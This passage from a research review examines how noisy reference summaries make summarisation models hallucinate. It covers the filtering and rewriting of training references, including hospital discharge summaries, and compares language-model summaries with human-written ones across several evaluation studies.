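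Guo and colleagues' filter had little effect on CNN/DailyMail but gave better results on XSum and XL-Sum, a newer BBC collection. It kept 58% of XSum and 53% of XL-Sum. They also trained a model on a random selection of the same size, which separates the effect of cleaner references from the effect of having fewer of them.

| Training set | DAE | BARTScore | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, all pairs | 0.420 | −2.452 | 21.78 |
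| XSum, random 58% | 0.413 | −2.386 | 20.27 |
| XSum, filtered 58% | 0.447 | −2.383 | 21.50 |
| XL-Sum, all pairs | 0.470 | −2.594 | 20.99 |
| XL-Sum, random 53% | 0.461 | −2.537 | 19.63 |
| XL-Sum, filtered 53% | 0.512 | −2.501 | 20.78 |

DAE and BARTScore both measure consistency with the article, and higher values are better. On DAE, only filtering helped. On BARTScore, training on a random 58% of XSum worked almost as well as training on the filtered 58%, so nearly all of the gain came from using less data. This fits the finding that longer training on XSum adds errors, since a smaller training set usually means fewer training steps. Guo and colleagues used the same scores to filter the references and to judge the outputs, which favours the filtered set, and they had no human ratings.

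Later work filters other kinds of training data in a similar way. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) starts with pairs of summaries in which one should be more faithful than the other, and discards the 27% to 37% of pairs on which its automatic scores disagree.

### Less data and more copying

Cao and colleagues object that dropping references shrinks the training set and pushes the model towards copying. How much the shrinkage matters depends on the dataset. Gigaword still has 2.7 million pairs after filtering, but Cochrane has only 245, which is very few for teaching BART to write long medical passages. In Guo and colleagues' test, random selections lowered ROUGE-2 by about 1.4 points, and filtering recovered most of that loss. Matsumaru and colleagues also tried replacing the discarded headlines with model-written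 ones, which restores the training set to its original size.

The size of the fine-tuning set may matter less for large language models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models answered factual questions best after fine-tuning on only 240 examples, and that more examples often made them worse. But answering factual questions is a different skill from writing a faithful summary.

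The objection about copying has more support. Words copied from the source are usually the easiest to predict, so a cutoff based on loss tends to keep the most extractive references. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, ignoring 70% of the references lowered the share of new words from 27.9% to 26.6%, and ignoring 70% of the words lowered it to 24.0%. The first drop is small and agrees with the modest increase in copying that Ladhak and colleagues measured on Gigaword.

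Rejection avoids extra copying partly by producing vague summaries. For example, "Details of a new cancer research centre have been revealed" is faithful, fluent and mostly in new words, but it omits details the article supports, such as the 150 additional researchers the centre will house. None of the faithfulness or copying scores in these experiments penalises such omissions. Where almost every reference contains something unsupported, as in the Cochrane data, rewriting the references could keep the supported details that filtering discards.

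## Hospital notes: rewriting references instead of discarding them

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which recounts the stay and sets out what should happen next. Researchers use these summaries as references and the notes staff wrote earlier in the stay as sources. Almost every reference contains something the notes lack, so a strict filter would discard nearly all of them. Two groups rewrote the references instead, one with software and the other by hand.

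### Why doctors' summaries go beyond the notes

A doctor who has treated someone for a week knows things that the paired notes omit. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, gives several reasons for the gaps: the dataset may lack some of the notes, the event may have happened on the day of discharge, staff may never have written it down, or the information may appear only in the record's tables. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, say that adding such information to summaries is common in practice and that these additions "usually should not be regarded as errors". But a model that receives only the notes has to guess these facts, just as models trained on Cochrane's lay summaries guessed search dates.

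Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, measured the gap between references and sources in MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The reference is the Brief Hospital Course, the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The source is every note written before discharge. On average, the source has 29 notes and 7,553 tokens, and the reference has 370 tokens. Only 60% of the medical entities in the references (diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and treatments) appeared in the notes. Keeping only references with no unsupported entity would leave fewer than 2,000, while the training set alone has about 45,000. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier filter of this kind that kept 99% of CNN/DailyMail and 66% of XSum.

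Counting whole facts gives an even lower figure. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split 200 complete discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into single facts and used a language model to check each fact against the earlier notes. The model found support for 18.8% of them, so a summariser that reproduced only the supported facts would leave out most of what the doctors wrote. Complete summaries include medication changes and follow-up plans, which doctors often settle at discharge. The notes also had to support the entire fact, not just the name of a drug.

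The references omit information as well as adding it. Adams cites a review in which 33% to 63% of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results, and 2% to 40% lacked the patient's medications at discharge.

### Rewriting unsupported sentences with software

Adams and colleagues kept every reference and rewrote only the sentences that the notes did not support:

1. Align. For each reference sentence, the software selects up to five sentences from the notes that are closest in meaning, favouring those that cover words the earlier choices missed. It adds another if a medical entity is still uncovered.
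2. Sort. A sentence counts as supported if it has no unsupported entities and its words closely match the aligned notes (a BERTScore precision of at least 0.75). About 417,000 sentences, or 41%, passed and stayed as they were. The other 595,000 needed revision.
3. Corrupt. Nobody had written corrected versions of those 595,000 sentences, so the researchers made artificial examples from the supported ones. They deleted part of a sentence, exchanged some of its entities for related ones, and had a BART model turn the result into a fluent but unsupported sentence.
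4. Train the reviser. A second BART model receives a corrupted sentence with the aligned notes and learns to restore the original. In some examples it receives an unrelated sentence from the same summary instead, which teaches it to ignore a hopeless sentence and summarise the notes.
5. Revise. The trained model writes ten versions of each unsupported sentence, which copy from the notes to different degrees.
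6. Choose. One setting takes the version that best matches the notes. Another subtracts a penalty for long copied fragments, which favours freer wording.

The reviser also learns to avoid unsupported revisions. If it gives a revision probability p, the loss is the usual −log p for a supported revision, but for an unsupported one it is −log(1 − p), which grows as p rises.

Two numbers control how heavily the reviser edits: the share of the new sentence's words that come from the old sentence, and the share that come from the notes. Adams and colleagues set the first share to the old sentence's existing overlap with the notes. If the reference were "Engineers closed the Alder Bridge on Monday", five of its seven words would appear in the bridge article, so the first share would be 0.71. They varied the second share. Without these controls, the reviser produced only one version and changed badly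 unsupported sentences too little, and the share of sentences in the final summaries that a classifier judged to follow from the notes fell from 76.3% to 62.5%.

Their main example is a patient with a flare-up of lung disease. The reference says that she coughed frequently and took two kinds of Robitussin, a cough medicine. The notes mention a cough but no Robitussin. The revision removes the medicine and says that on arrival she "was on BiPAP and had a cough". The notes do mention BiPAP, which is breathing support through a mask, but they say that staff took her off it before the transfer and that she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The revision seems to have replaced an addition that was probably true with a misreading of the source, which entity matching would miss because BiPAP appears in the notes.

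### What the revised references changed

Adams and colleagues trained the same summariser, a version of BART for long documents, on each set of references. All columns except the first two are percentages.

| References | Training pairs | Unsupported entities in references | Unsupported entities in output | Output sentences that follow from the notes | Supported reference entities in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
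| Original | 45,000 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 45,000 at first | – | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Filtered | 6,000 | 4.3 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by copied ones | 45,000 | 0 | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Revised, closest match | 45,000 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Revised, freer wording | 45,000 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

When trained on the original references, the model added unsupported entities almost as often as the doctors had. Training on revised references cut this rate by about 90% and made the summaries more informative, since they included more of the supported entities from the doctors' versions. Loss truncation hardly reduced unsupported entities. Adams and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to add unsupported facts during its initial training on all the references, and that high loss doesn't reliably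 indicate an unsupported fact. Loss truncation also has few clean references to keep when nearly all of them are noisy.

The filtered references were almost as clean as the revised ones, yet the model trained on them produced three to five times as many unsupported entities. One reason is probably the small number of examples. Another may be that filtering favours patients with thorough notes, because their references tend to be better supported. The filtered training set would then contain few sparse records, which also occur in the test set.

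The fourth set of references, made by copying, contained no unsupported entities. However, the model trained on it made slightly more unsupported statements than the model trained on the closest-match revisions, and its summaries included clutter from the notes, such as headings and long lists of vital signs.

Some of the measured improvement is circular, because the researchers used entity matching and BERTScore both to prepare the references and to score the output. They did not use the entailment classifier that produced the fifth column's scores to revise the references, and those scores also rose by a large amount. An experienced clinician spent four days reading the notes of ten patients and rating three summaries per patient from 1 to 5, and these ratings showed a large gain too.

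| References used in training | Consistency with notes | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Filtered | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Revised, freer wording | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The rise in consistency from 1.5 to 3.5 is large even for a sample of ten patients. The revised references scored 0.3 higher than the filtered ones, a difference of three rating points in total that could easily be chance. With the revised references, individual sentences stayed as fluent as before, while filtering lowered fluency, apparently because it left the model too few examples to learn from.

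Revision lowered coherence, or how well the sentences fit together, from 3.5 to 2.7. The reviser works on one sentence at a time, without information about where it belongs in the summary. One resulting summary of an injured patient opened with a scan finding instead of the reason for admission, and ended by mentioning a repeat scan without giving its result. The drop is uncertain, because coherence ratings varied widely and the revised version was the most coherent of the three for three of the ten patients.

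Adams and colleagues also tested whether the reviser merely encourages copying. They used it to correct finished summaries and compared sentences with similar levels of copying before and after correction. More of the corrected sentences followed from the notes, though the gap narrowed among sentences that were nearly all copied. Ladhak and colleagues called for this kind of comparison, but it tests the reviser as an editor and does not show how much of the improvement in the retrained summarisers came from copying.

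### Cleaning 100 summaries by hand

Hegselmann and colleagues asked whether a large language model needs thousands of corrected references or only a few good ones. The model's task was to write a summary for the patient in everyday language. The references were discharge instructions that doctors had written for patients at the same Boston hospital, and the source was the Brief Hospital Course, the text used as the reference in the earlier experiment. Using only this part of the record as the source kept the checking manageable, but made more of the doctors' statements look unsupported, since the support might be elsewhere in the record.

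Two sixth-year medical students working in a hospital marked every unsupported, contradicted or incorrect statement in 100 of the doctors' summaries. They allowed general medical advice, such as telling patients to take their medication as prescribed. Each spent 30 hours marking and another six agreeing on the final labels. They found 286 problems, of which only 15 contradicted the source and nearly all the rest were additions.

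The researchers used these labels to make two new datasets. For "Cleaned", they removed each marked statement or replaced it with a useful fact from the source. For "Cleaned & Improved", they also corrected typing errors, leftover formatting and other language faults.

They then fine-tuned one version of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. Each of the five versions summarised the same 20 cases, and the annotators labelled the results in shuffled order. The table gives averages per summary, with standard deviations in brackets.

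| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Medical jargon | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 (2.39) | 3.77 (1.33) | 1.05 (0.84) | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 (1.99) | 3.73 (1.45) | 1.68 (1.23) | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.93 (0.80) | 1.07 (0.99) | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.97 (0.80) | 1.25 (1.18) | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.82 (0.61) | 0.70 (1.03) | 165 |

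Cleaning the training summaries reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40% without making its summaries shorter or less complete. In one example, the source says only that the patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, might need to rise after discharge. The model trained on the original summaries wrote that the patient should increase it to 1,000 milligrams twice a day, while the one trained on cleaned summaries wrote that the patient should see a doctor about the diabetes medication. Both models wrongly included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

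The types of error changed as one would expect if noisy references had taught the model to add unsupported information. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to seven and unsupported statements about medication from nine to one. Those two types account for 17 of the 21 hallucinations that disappeared. Contradictions of the source went from three to four, so cleaner references did not visibly reduce misreadings.

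Twenty cases are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. If the two sets of Llama scores were independent, a difference of at least 1.05 would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Both models summarised the same cases, so comparing them case by case might give a firmer result, but the published averages and standard deviations don't allow that. By the same rough calculation, a rise in jargon at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time, although Hegselmann and colleagues describe the rise as not substantial. It may have come from the cleaning, if some of the facts that replaced unsupported statements kept the wording of the clinical notes.

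GPT-4's averages are based on totals of only 14 hallucinations with five noisy examples, eight with cleaned examples and nine with no examples. These totals suggest that noisy examples may do some harm and that cleaning them removes it. But the cleaned examples were hardly better than none, and GPT-4 without examples used the least jargon and missed the fewest key facts.

### How readers rated the summaries

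The researchers used the third dataset, with improved language, in a separate test of quality. The same two annotators rated summaries of the 20 cases from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, simplicity, fluency and coherence. Some summaries were written by the doctors, and others came from Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, which had both learned from the Cleaned & Improved examples. The rest came from GPT-4 without examples and from LED, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 21,000 uncorrected references.

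The doctors, LED and Llama all had median ratings of 4 for simplicity, fluency and coherence. Llama's median for consistency was 4, against 3 for the doctors and LED. But the annotators checked the doctors' summaries only against the Brief Hospital Course, which was unfair to the doctors. GPT-4 did better than all three on every quality, with medians of 5 for simplicity, fluency and coherence. Giving it examples slightly improved consistency and slightly worsened relevance and simplicity.

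These ratings can't isolate the effect of improving the language, because the test included no Llama model trained on the original summaries or on summaries that had only been cleaned. The two raters also agreed much less about fluency and coherence than about consistency, and no patients took part.

### Could software do the cleaning?

Cleaning by hand took each annotator about 20 minutes per summary, including discussions, so a large dataset would need software. Hegselmann and colleagues tested two automatic methods against their labels for the doctors' summaries. The first matched medical entities, using word vectors to recognise synonyms. It found 16% of the labelled problems, and only 8% of the passages it flagged were real problems. The second, GPT-4 with its best prompt, found 21%, and 20% of its flags were right.

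These results raise doubts about the sorting step in the earlier method, which also relied on entity matching. The two methods differ, however, because Adams and colleagues used different software and also compared meaning, and summaries in everyday language are harder to match with clinical notes. Some of the sentences their software classified as supported may still contain additions that involve no entity, such as "mild", which Llama put before "pneumonia" without any basis in the source.

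### Prompting and checking without new references

Newer models can summarise hospital notes from a prompt alone, so they need not learn from doctors' summaries. Dua and colleagues gave the notes of their 200 admissions to Llama 3.3 70B and to Med42, a model of the same size specialised in medicine. The checker found support for 65.4% of the facts in Llama's summaries and 63.5% of those in Med42's, more than three times the share for the doctors. Some of the remaining third are not errors, because the checker rejected inferences and required a single portion of the notes to support the whole fact. The models also chose different content from the doctors. Llama included 33% of the supported facts in the doctors' summaries, and Med42 included 43%.

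Language models of this generation can still produce unsupported entities when fine-tuned on uncorrected hospital references. Adams found that fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Zephyr, were highly prone to this. Adams reduced the problem by having the model list the entities it would use from the notes before writing each sentence. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, found that Mistral improved with fine-tuning but still lagged behind larger commercial models. Mistral and the commercial models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the references.

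Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its draft. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, describe a system with four steps:

1. It selects the sentences of the notes that seem most important.
2. A language model writes a draft from them.
3. The system flags a draft sentence if a second prompt finds no explicit support for it in the notes, or if the model paid little attention to the notes while writing it.
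4. The model rewrites the flagged sentences. The cycle repeats until the attention scores settle, no new sentences are flagged or the system reaches a limit.

In one example, according to the notes, a patient was in good health until ten days ago, but the draft describes him as a "10-year-old male". The system flagged the phrase. It also flagged a claim that the patient's tumour was benign, when the laboratory result was still pending.

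The published formula for the first step is flawed because it would give every sentence a score of exactly 1. It adds up all of a sentence's attention weights and divides by the number of words times the number of attention heads (parallel sets of weights), but the weights for each word in each head already add up to one. The actual program presumably computes something else.

Piya and Beheshti had another language model rate the summaries from 1 to 5. On hospital records, the hallucination rating, where 1 is best, fell from 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B alone to 1.88 with their system. Completeness rose from 3.25 to 3.43, but coherence fell from 4.38 to 3.88. Rewriting the references had also seemed to reduce coherence, and both methods repair individual sentences without planning the whole text.

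A survey of 23 people gave a more impressive result. They rated the severity of hallucinations in three clinical notes, and the average rating fell from between 3.7 and 4.1 for the drafts to about 2 for the corrected versions. But all three drafts contained hallucinations, so the survey shows that the system can repair a bad draft and is little evidence of how often it helps or whether it damages good ones. Both tests also used small models, which leave more to correct than current frontier models would.

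Evidence from working hospitals is more favourable to prompted models than these tests on small models. In April 2025, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a language model had written. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

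*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians using summaries built into their record system. They too reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination could have affected treatment, because the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

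## Newly written references and general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models could summarise without training on a dataset's references, but researchers still compared the models' summaries with those old references, and some concluded that the models had become better than human writers. When one team paid people to write new summaries, most of the models' advantage disappeared. A large study in 2026 then found that human summaries were clearly better.

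### Instruction tuning and model size

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. The references in CNN/DailyMail are website highlights, and those in XSum are the opening sentences of BBC stories. Every model received five example articles with their references before the article it had to summarise. The paper also tested six OpenAI models without examples, using only an instruction such as "Summarize the article in three sentences".

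Three crowdworkers judged whether each summary was faithful and scored it from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance (how well it selects the important content). The researchers left out fluency because the models' output was mostly fluent. In the table, Instruct Ada and Instruct Davinci are instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, and Pegasus is a smaller model fine-tuned on the references.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
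|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), instruction only | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 | 80% | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 | 69% | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| Instruct Ada (350 million), instruction only | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 | 81% | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Davinci (175 billion), instruction only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |
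| Pegasus | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Original references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |

Instruction tuning trains a model on many different tasks phrased as instructions, using written answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. This tuning mattered more than model size. With an instruction alone, Instruct Ada beat the untuned GPT-3 on all six measures, although GPT-3 is about 500 times as large. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction. After summarising an article about a £140,000 handbag, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" It also described the bag as the most expensive in the world, which contradicted the article.

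Size still helped among the tuned models, since Instruct Davinci was much more faithful on XSum than Instruct Ada. Zhang's team inferred the tuned models' sizes from their names because OpenAI had not published the training details. The team suggests that tuning may have worked partly because it used better reference summaries than those in the public datasets.

### What the old references did to models and scores

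Adding five XSum references to the prompt lowered Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 97% to 77% and raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83. Because the model and test articles stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that references can make a model's writing both smoother and less faithful. Untuned GPT-3 became less faithful and more coherent too, although it also needed the examples to identify the task. CNN/DailyMail examples hardly changed Instruct Davinci's faithfulness or coherence.

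The test did not include a run with five faithful XSum-style examples, which would have been a useful comparison. It also used only one set of examples per dataset, all from very short articles of 50 to 150 tokens. Short articles probably leave out more of what their references mention, so these five examples may have been noisier than average.

Fine-tuning on the same references had a similar effect. Pegasus was 97% faithful on CNN/DailyMail and 57% on XSum, where it was more coherent than Instruct Davinci prompted without examples. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that prompting is better than fine-tuning, since a model fine-tuned on good references might do much better.

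The references also distorted the automatic scores. The researchers ranked the systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For faithfulness, tau was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 on XSum, so on XSum the systems with higher ROUGE-L tended to be rated less faithful. For coherence on XSum, where the references themselves did fairly well, tau was 0.71.

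### Paying writers for new summaries

To get better human summaries, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through Upwork and paid them $4 a summary. The writers summarised 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article. They wrote about 50 words per summary, as if for a newsletter. For XSum, they received the whole story, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes.

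Crowdworkers judged 93% of a sample of the freelancers' summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references. Coherence rose from 3.59 to 4.39 and relevance from 3.45 to 4.26. The freelancers also reworded freely, with a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.1, whereas Instruct Davinci copied long passages and scored 0.92 and 12.1. Writers can therefore reword a news story without adding unsupported material, and most of the unsupported material in the original references came from the way researchers had collected them.

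Instruct Davinci had scored 98% for faithfulness, 4.26 for coherence and 4.40 for relevance, but on summaries of a different length. For a direct comparison, the researchers had it write summaries of about 50 words too, which meant asking for 25 because it always exceeded the requested length. Six people compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the model. Overall, they liked the two equally. They judged the freelancer's summary to contain more facts in 51.1% of cases, so rewording had not added noticeably more information.

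Although the model and the freelancers tied overall, the raters disagreed a lot. Their agreement on overall preference was only 0.07, barely better than chance. Some consistently leaned towards the model and others towards the freelancers. One rater, who had also written summaries for the study and used plenty of new wording in them, still preferred the model's more copied text 57% of the time.

### Human summaries against the models of early 2026

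Later in 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human references on five tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code, in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. Raters preferred the models' summaries on every task. Other annotators counted 43 hallucinated sentences in GPT-4's 250 summaries and 151 in the human ones. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

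Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested that conclusion on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. All five developers have since released newer models, so the results describe the systems of spring 2026. The human summaries came from five existing datasets:

- CNNSum: synopses of long Chinese web novels (it has no connection with the broadcaster CNN)
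- SciNews: news articles about research papers, written for the public
- DiverseSumm: summaries of several news reports on one event
- VISTA: the abstracts of papers presented in recorded conference talks
- EurLexSum: official summaries of EU laws in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 sources, three crowdworkers read one human summary and five model summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six by overall quality.

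The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. On average, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence. The guidelines defined coherence as organisation, grammar and ease of reading, which covers much of what this report means by fluency. The models used simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues think this made the models' text easier to read but less dense.

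Changing the models' instructions altered these results only slightly. In a subset of 120 sources, human summaries won 68% of comparisons on faithfulness. They won 64% when the models checked and revised their own drafts, and 74% when the models received a one-sentence instruction instead of detailed guidance.

As an illustration, the researchers asked each of the five models to write an abstract of their own unpublished paper, and found at least one error in every abstract. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, but the paper found that GPT-5.4 had. Claude wrote that the paper used eight measures of language, but it used seven. Both are intrinsic errors in fluent prose, though a test on one paper can't show how common such errors are.

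The models may have seen the original human references in training, which would have put those references at an unfair disadvantage. So 81 crowdworkers wrote 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. On all five datasets, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger with the new summaries than with the original references for the same sources. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier exposure had helped the models. But the new writers also followed the instructions given to the models, which the original writers had never received, and that alone could explain such small gains. There were also only 24 new summaries per dataset.

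### Checking claims against the source and the web

Raters in this study first checked a claim against the source, but could use reliable outside references for general knowledge assumed in the source. Their "faithfulness" score therefore partly measures factuality.

The automatic checks favoured the human summaries more strongly. The researchers used four published methods to split each summary into single claims and check them against the source and the web, with GPT-5.4 deciding whether each claim was supported. On a scale from 0 to 1, human summaries averaged 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models'. The researchers then repeated the checks without the web. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source alone supported, averaged over the four methods.

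| Dataset | Human | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 84.3 | 78.0 | +6.3 |
| SciNews | 68.9 | 74.1 | −5.2 |
| DiverseSumm | 81.6 | 75.1 | +6.5 |
| VISTA | 79.8 | 73.4 | +6.4 |
| EurLexSum | 85.0 | 78.7 | +6.3 |

SciNews is the exception because its references are news articles. Journalists explaining a research paper add background that the paper lacks, as Cochrane's lay summaries do. Once the methods could search the web again, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other datasets. On the other four, human summaries scored highest even when only the source counted as evidence, so true background knowledge can't explain their whole advantage.

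The recovery on SciNews may be partly artificial. These news articles are online, so a search for evidence could find the article that made the claim, or a copy of it, unless the software excluded such pages. A newly generated summary doesn't have this advantage because no copy of it has been published.

### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the human summaries explains much of the difference. Pu and colleagues built their news and dialogue datasets with the same methods as older ones. For example, they took recent highlights from the Daily Mail's website. In their human summaries of grouped news articles, 73% of the hallucinations were extrinsic, which suggests that the writers knew things that weren't in the paired articles.

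Models also did better in other studies that used existing texts. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), evaluators chose the best of three summaries of a research paper, one taken from a human reviewer and two written by language models. The models received 83% of the votes, but random voting would have given them 67%, so the preference is weaker than the 83% suggests.

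Summaries written for the purpose did better. In *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025), volunteers preferred newly written summaries of Norwegian news to model-generated ones in 138 cases and the reverse in eight. However, some of the model-generated summaries repeated a sentence more than ten times. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) provides a harder test. The specialists compared a human-written summary with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and 52% of their responses ranked the human one first, about twice the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet was close behind.

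Most of the references that Liu and colleagues used are also existing texts, but several, such as the EU's official summaries, were written by professionals whose job was to summarise the source document. These set a higher standard for comparison than a website's highlights.

The tasks also differ, since Zhang's team used ordinary news stories while some of the Chinese novels run to more than 100,000 characters. Human writers may have an advantage on longer texts. When Liu's team had language models judge the SciNews summaries, the human-written ones scored higher on faithfulness, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. On coherence, model-written summaries scored slightly higher for short papers, but human-written ones scored higher for long papers.

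A long source does not always make a model less faithful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, split summaries of 1,800 conversations into single facts and had a language model check them against the source. GPT-5 scored 96.4%, the human references 81.6%, and GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model overall, 93.4%. On meeting transcripts, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 98.2%.

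The human references scored roughly 80% in this study and in most of the source-only tests by Liu and colleagues. The models scored above 90% in one study and below 80% in the other. Harder sources may explain some of that gap, but the checking methods also differ, and a strict checker can reject claims that a careful reader would accept. The difference between human and model scores within each study is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

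Zhou's references are also very short. Those for media interviews average under 50 tokens, while each interview has a checklist of about 15 key facts. The references covered only 18% of these facts, but a summary that short could hardly have covered them all. The references are therefore poor evidence of what a person could write with more space.

Finally, the studies prepared their raters differently. Liu's team admitted only 167 of 787 applicants, whose scores on 20 test sources matched an expert's. They reminded raters of the standard when agreement fell and excluded people whose ratings diverged from the others'. Their raters agreed well, at 0.70 or above on every quality. The six raters in the earlier study passed a test on counting facts but judged overall preference by their own taste. A shared standard gives more stable results, but those results depend heavily on what the experts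 value.

### Does an overall rating reward fluency over faithfulness?

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured models because raters gave only a single overall preference, in which smooth writing can outweigh missing or false content. Their own results don't fully fit this explanation, because human summaries had win rates of 66% to 90% in an overall ranking too, despite trailing two of the models on coherence. But the raters ranked the summaries only after scoring the four qualities separately, which probably made them pay more attention to content.

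Other experiments support the argument more directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers give 900 texts an overall score and another group mark specific errors. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered the overall score, but much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters therefore gave little weight to faithfulness, but grammatical errors were too rare to measure how much weight they gave to fluency.

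Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared accuracy and fluency directly by planting errors in GPT-4's answers to 40 general questions. They converted people's choices between answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Among crowdworkers, correct answers with bad grammar scored 1015 and well-written answers with several major factual errors scored 1025, which means the false answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts' choices gave the correct but ungrammatical answers 1108 and the false ones 892, so the correct answer would win about 78% of the time. These answers had no source text, whereas people checking a summary can compare it with the original document.

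Raters may not use the source document even when they have it. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), crowdworkers scored summaries by 12 systems twice, first without the article and then with it. The second time, they had to judge how well each summary covered the article's important content. The systems' average scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.93, and both sets of scores rose with summary length. In a smaller sample, a rater's score without the article predicted their later score better than other raters' scores with the article did.

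Confident wording can also mislead human raters. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write assertively, crowdworkers missed more of the errors that the researchers had found. Overall scores also correlated with how assertive a text seemed (0.68), though this may be because better texts sound more confident.

An overall preference is therefore a weak test of faithfulness, especially with untrained raters. Still, fluency doesn't explain every win for the models. Pu and colleagues counted hallucinations separately and found far fewer in GPT-4's summaries than in the human ones, so those references would also have lost a comparison based on faithfulness.

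Asking about each quality separately helps only if raters can tell the qualities apart. Zhang and colleagues dropped their questions about coherence and relevance after a pilot test in which raters couldn't separate either quality from overall preference. Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy but did not significantly improve the judgements of crowdworkers, who rarely checked facts unless an error was obvious.

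## Scoring against the reference or against the source

Careful human rating is slow and expensive, so most comparisons of summarisers rely on automatic scores. Reference-based scores such as ROUGE and source-based scores such as entailment can rank the same outputs in opposite orders, and either kind can rank a worse output first.

Suppose a local paper prints this:

> Millbrook council met on Thursday evening to discuss its budget. Councillors voted to close the town library in March because they cannot pay for the new roof it needs.

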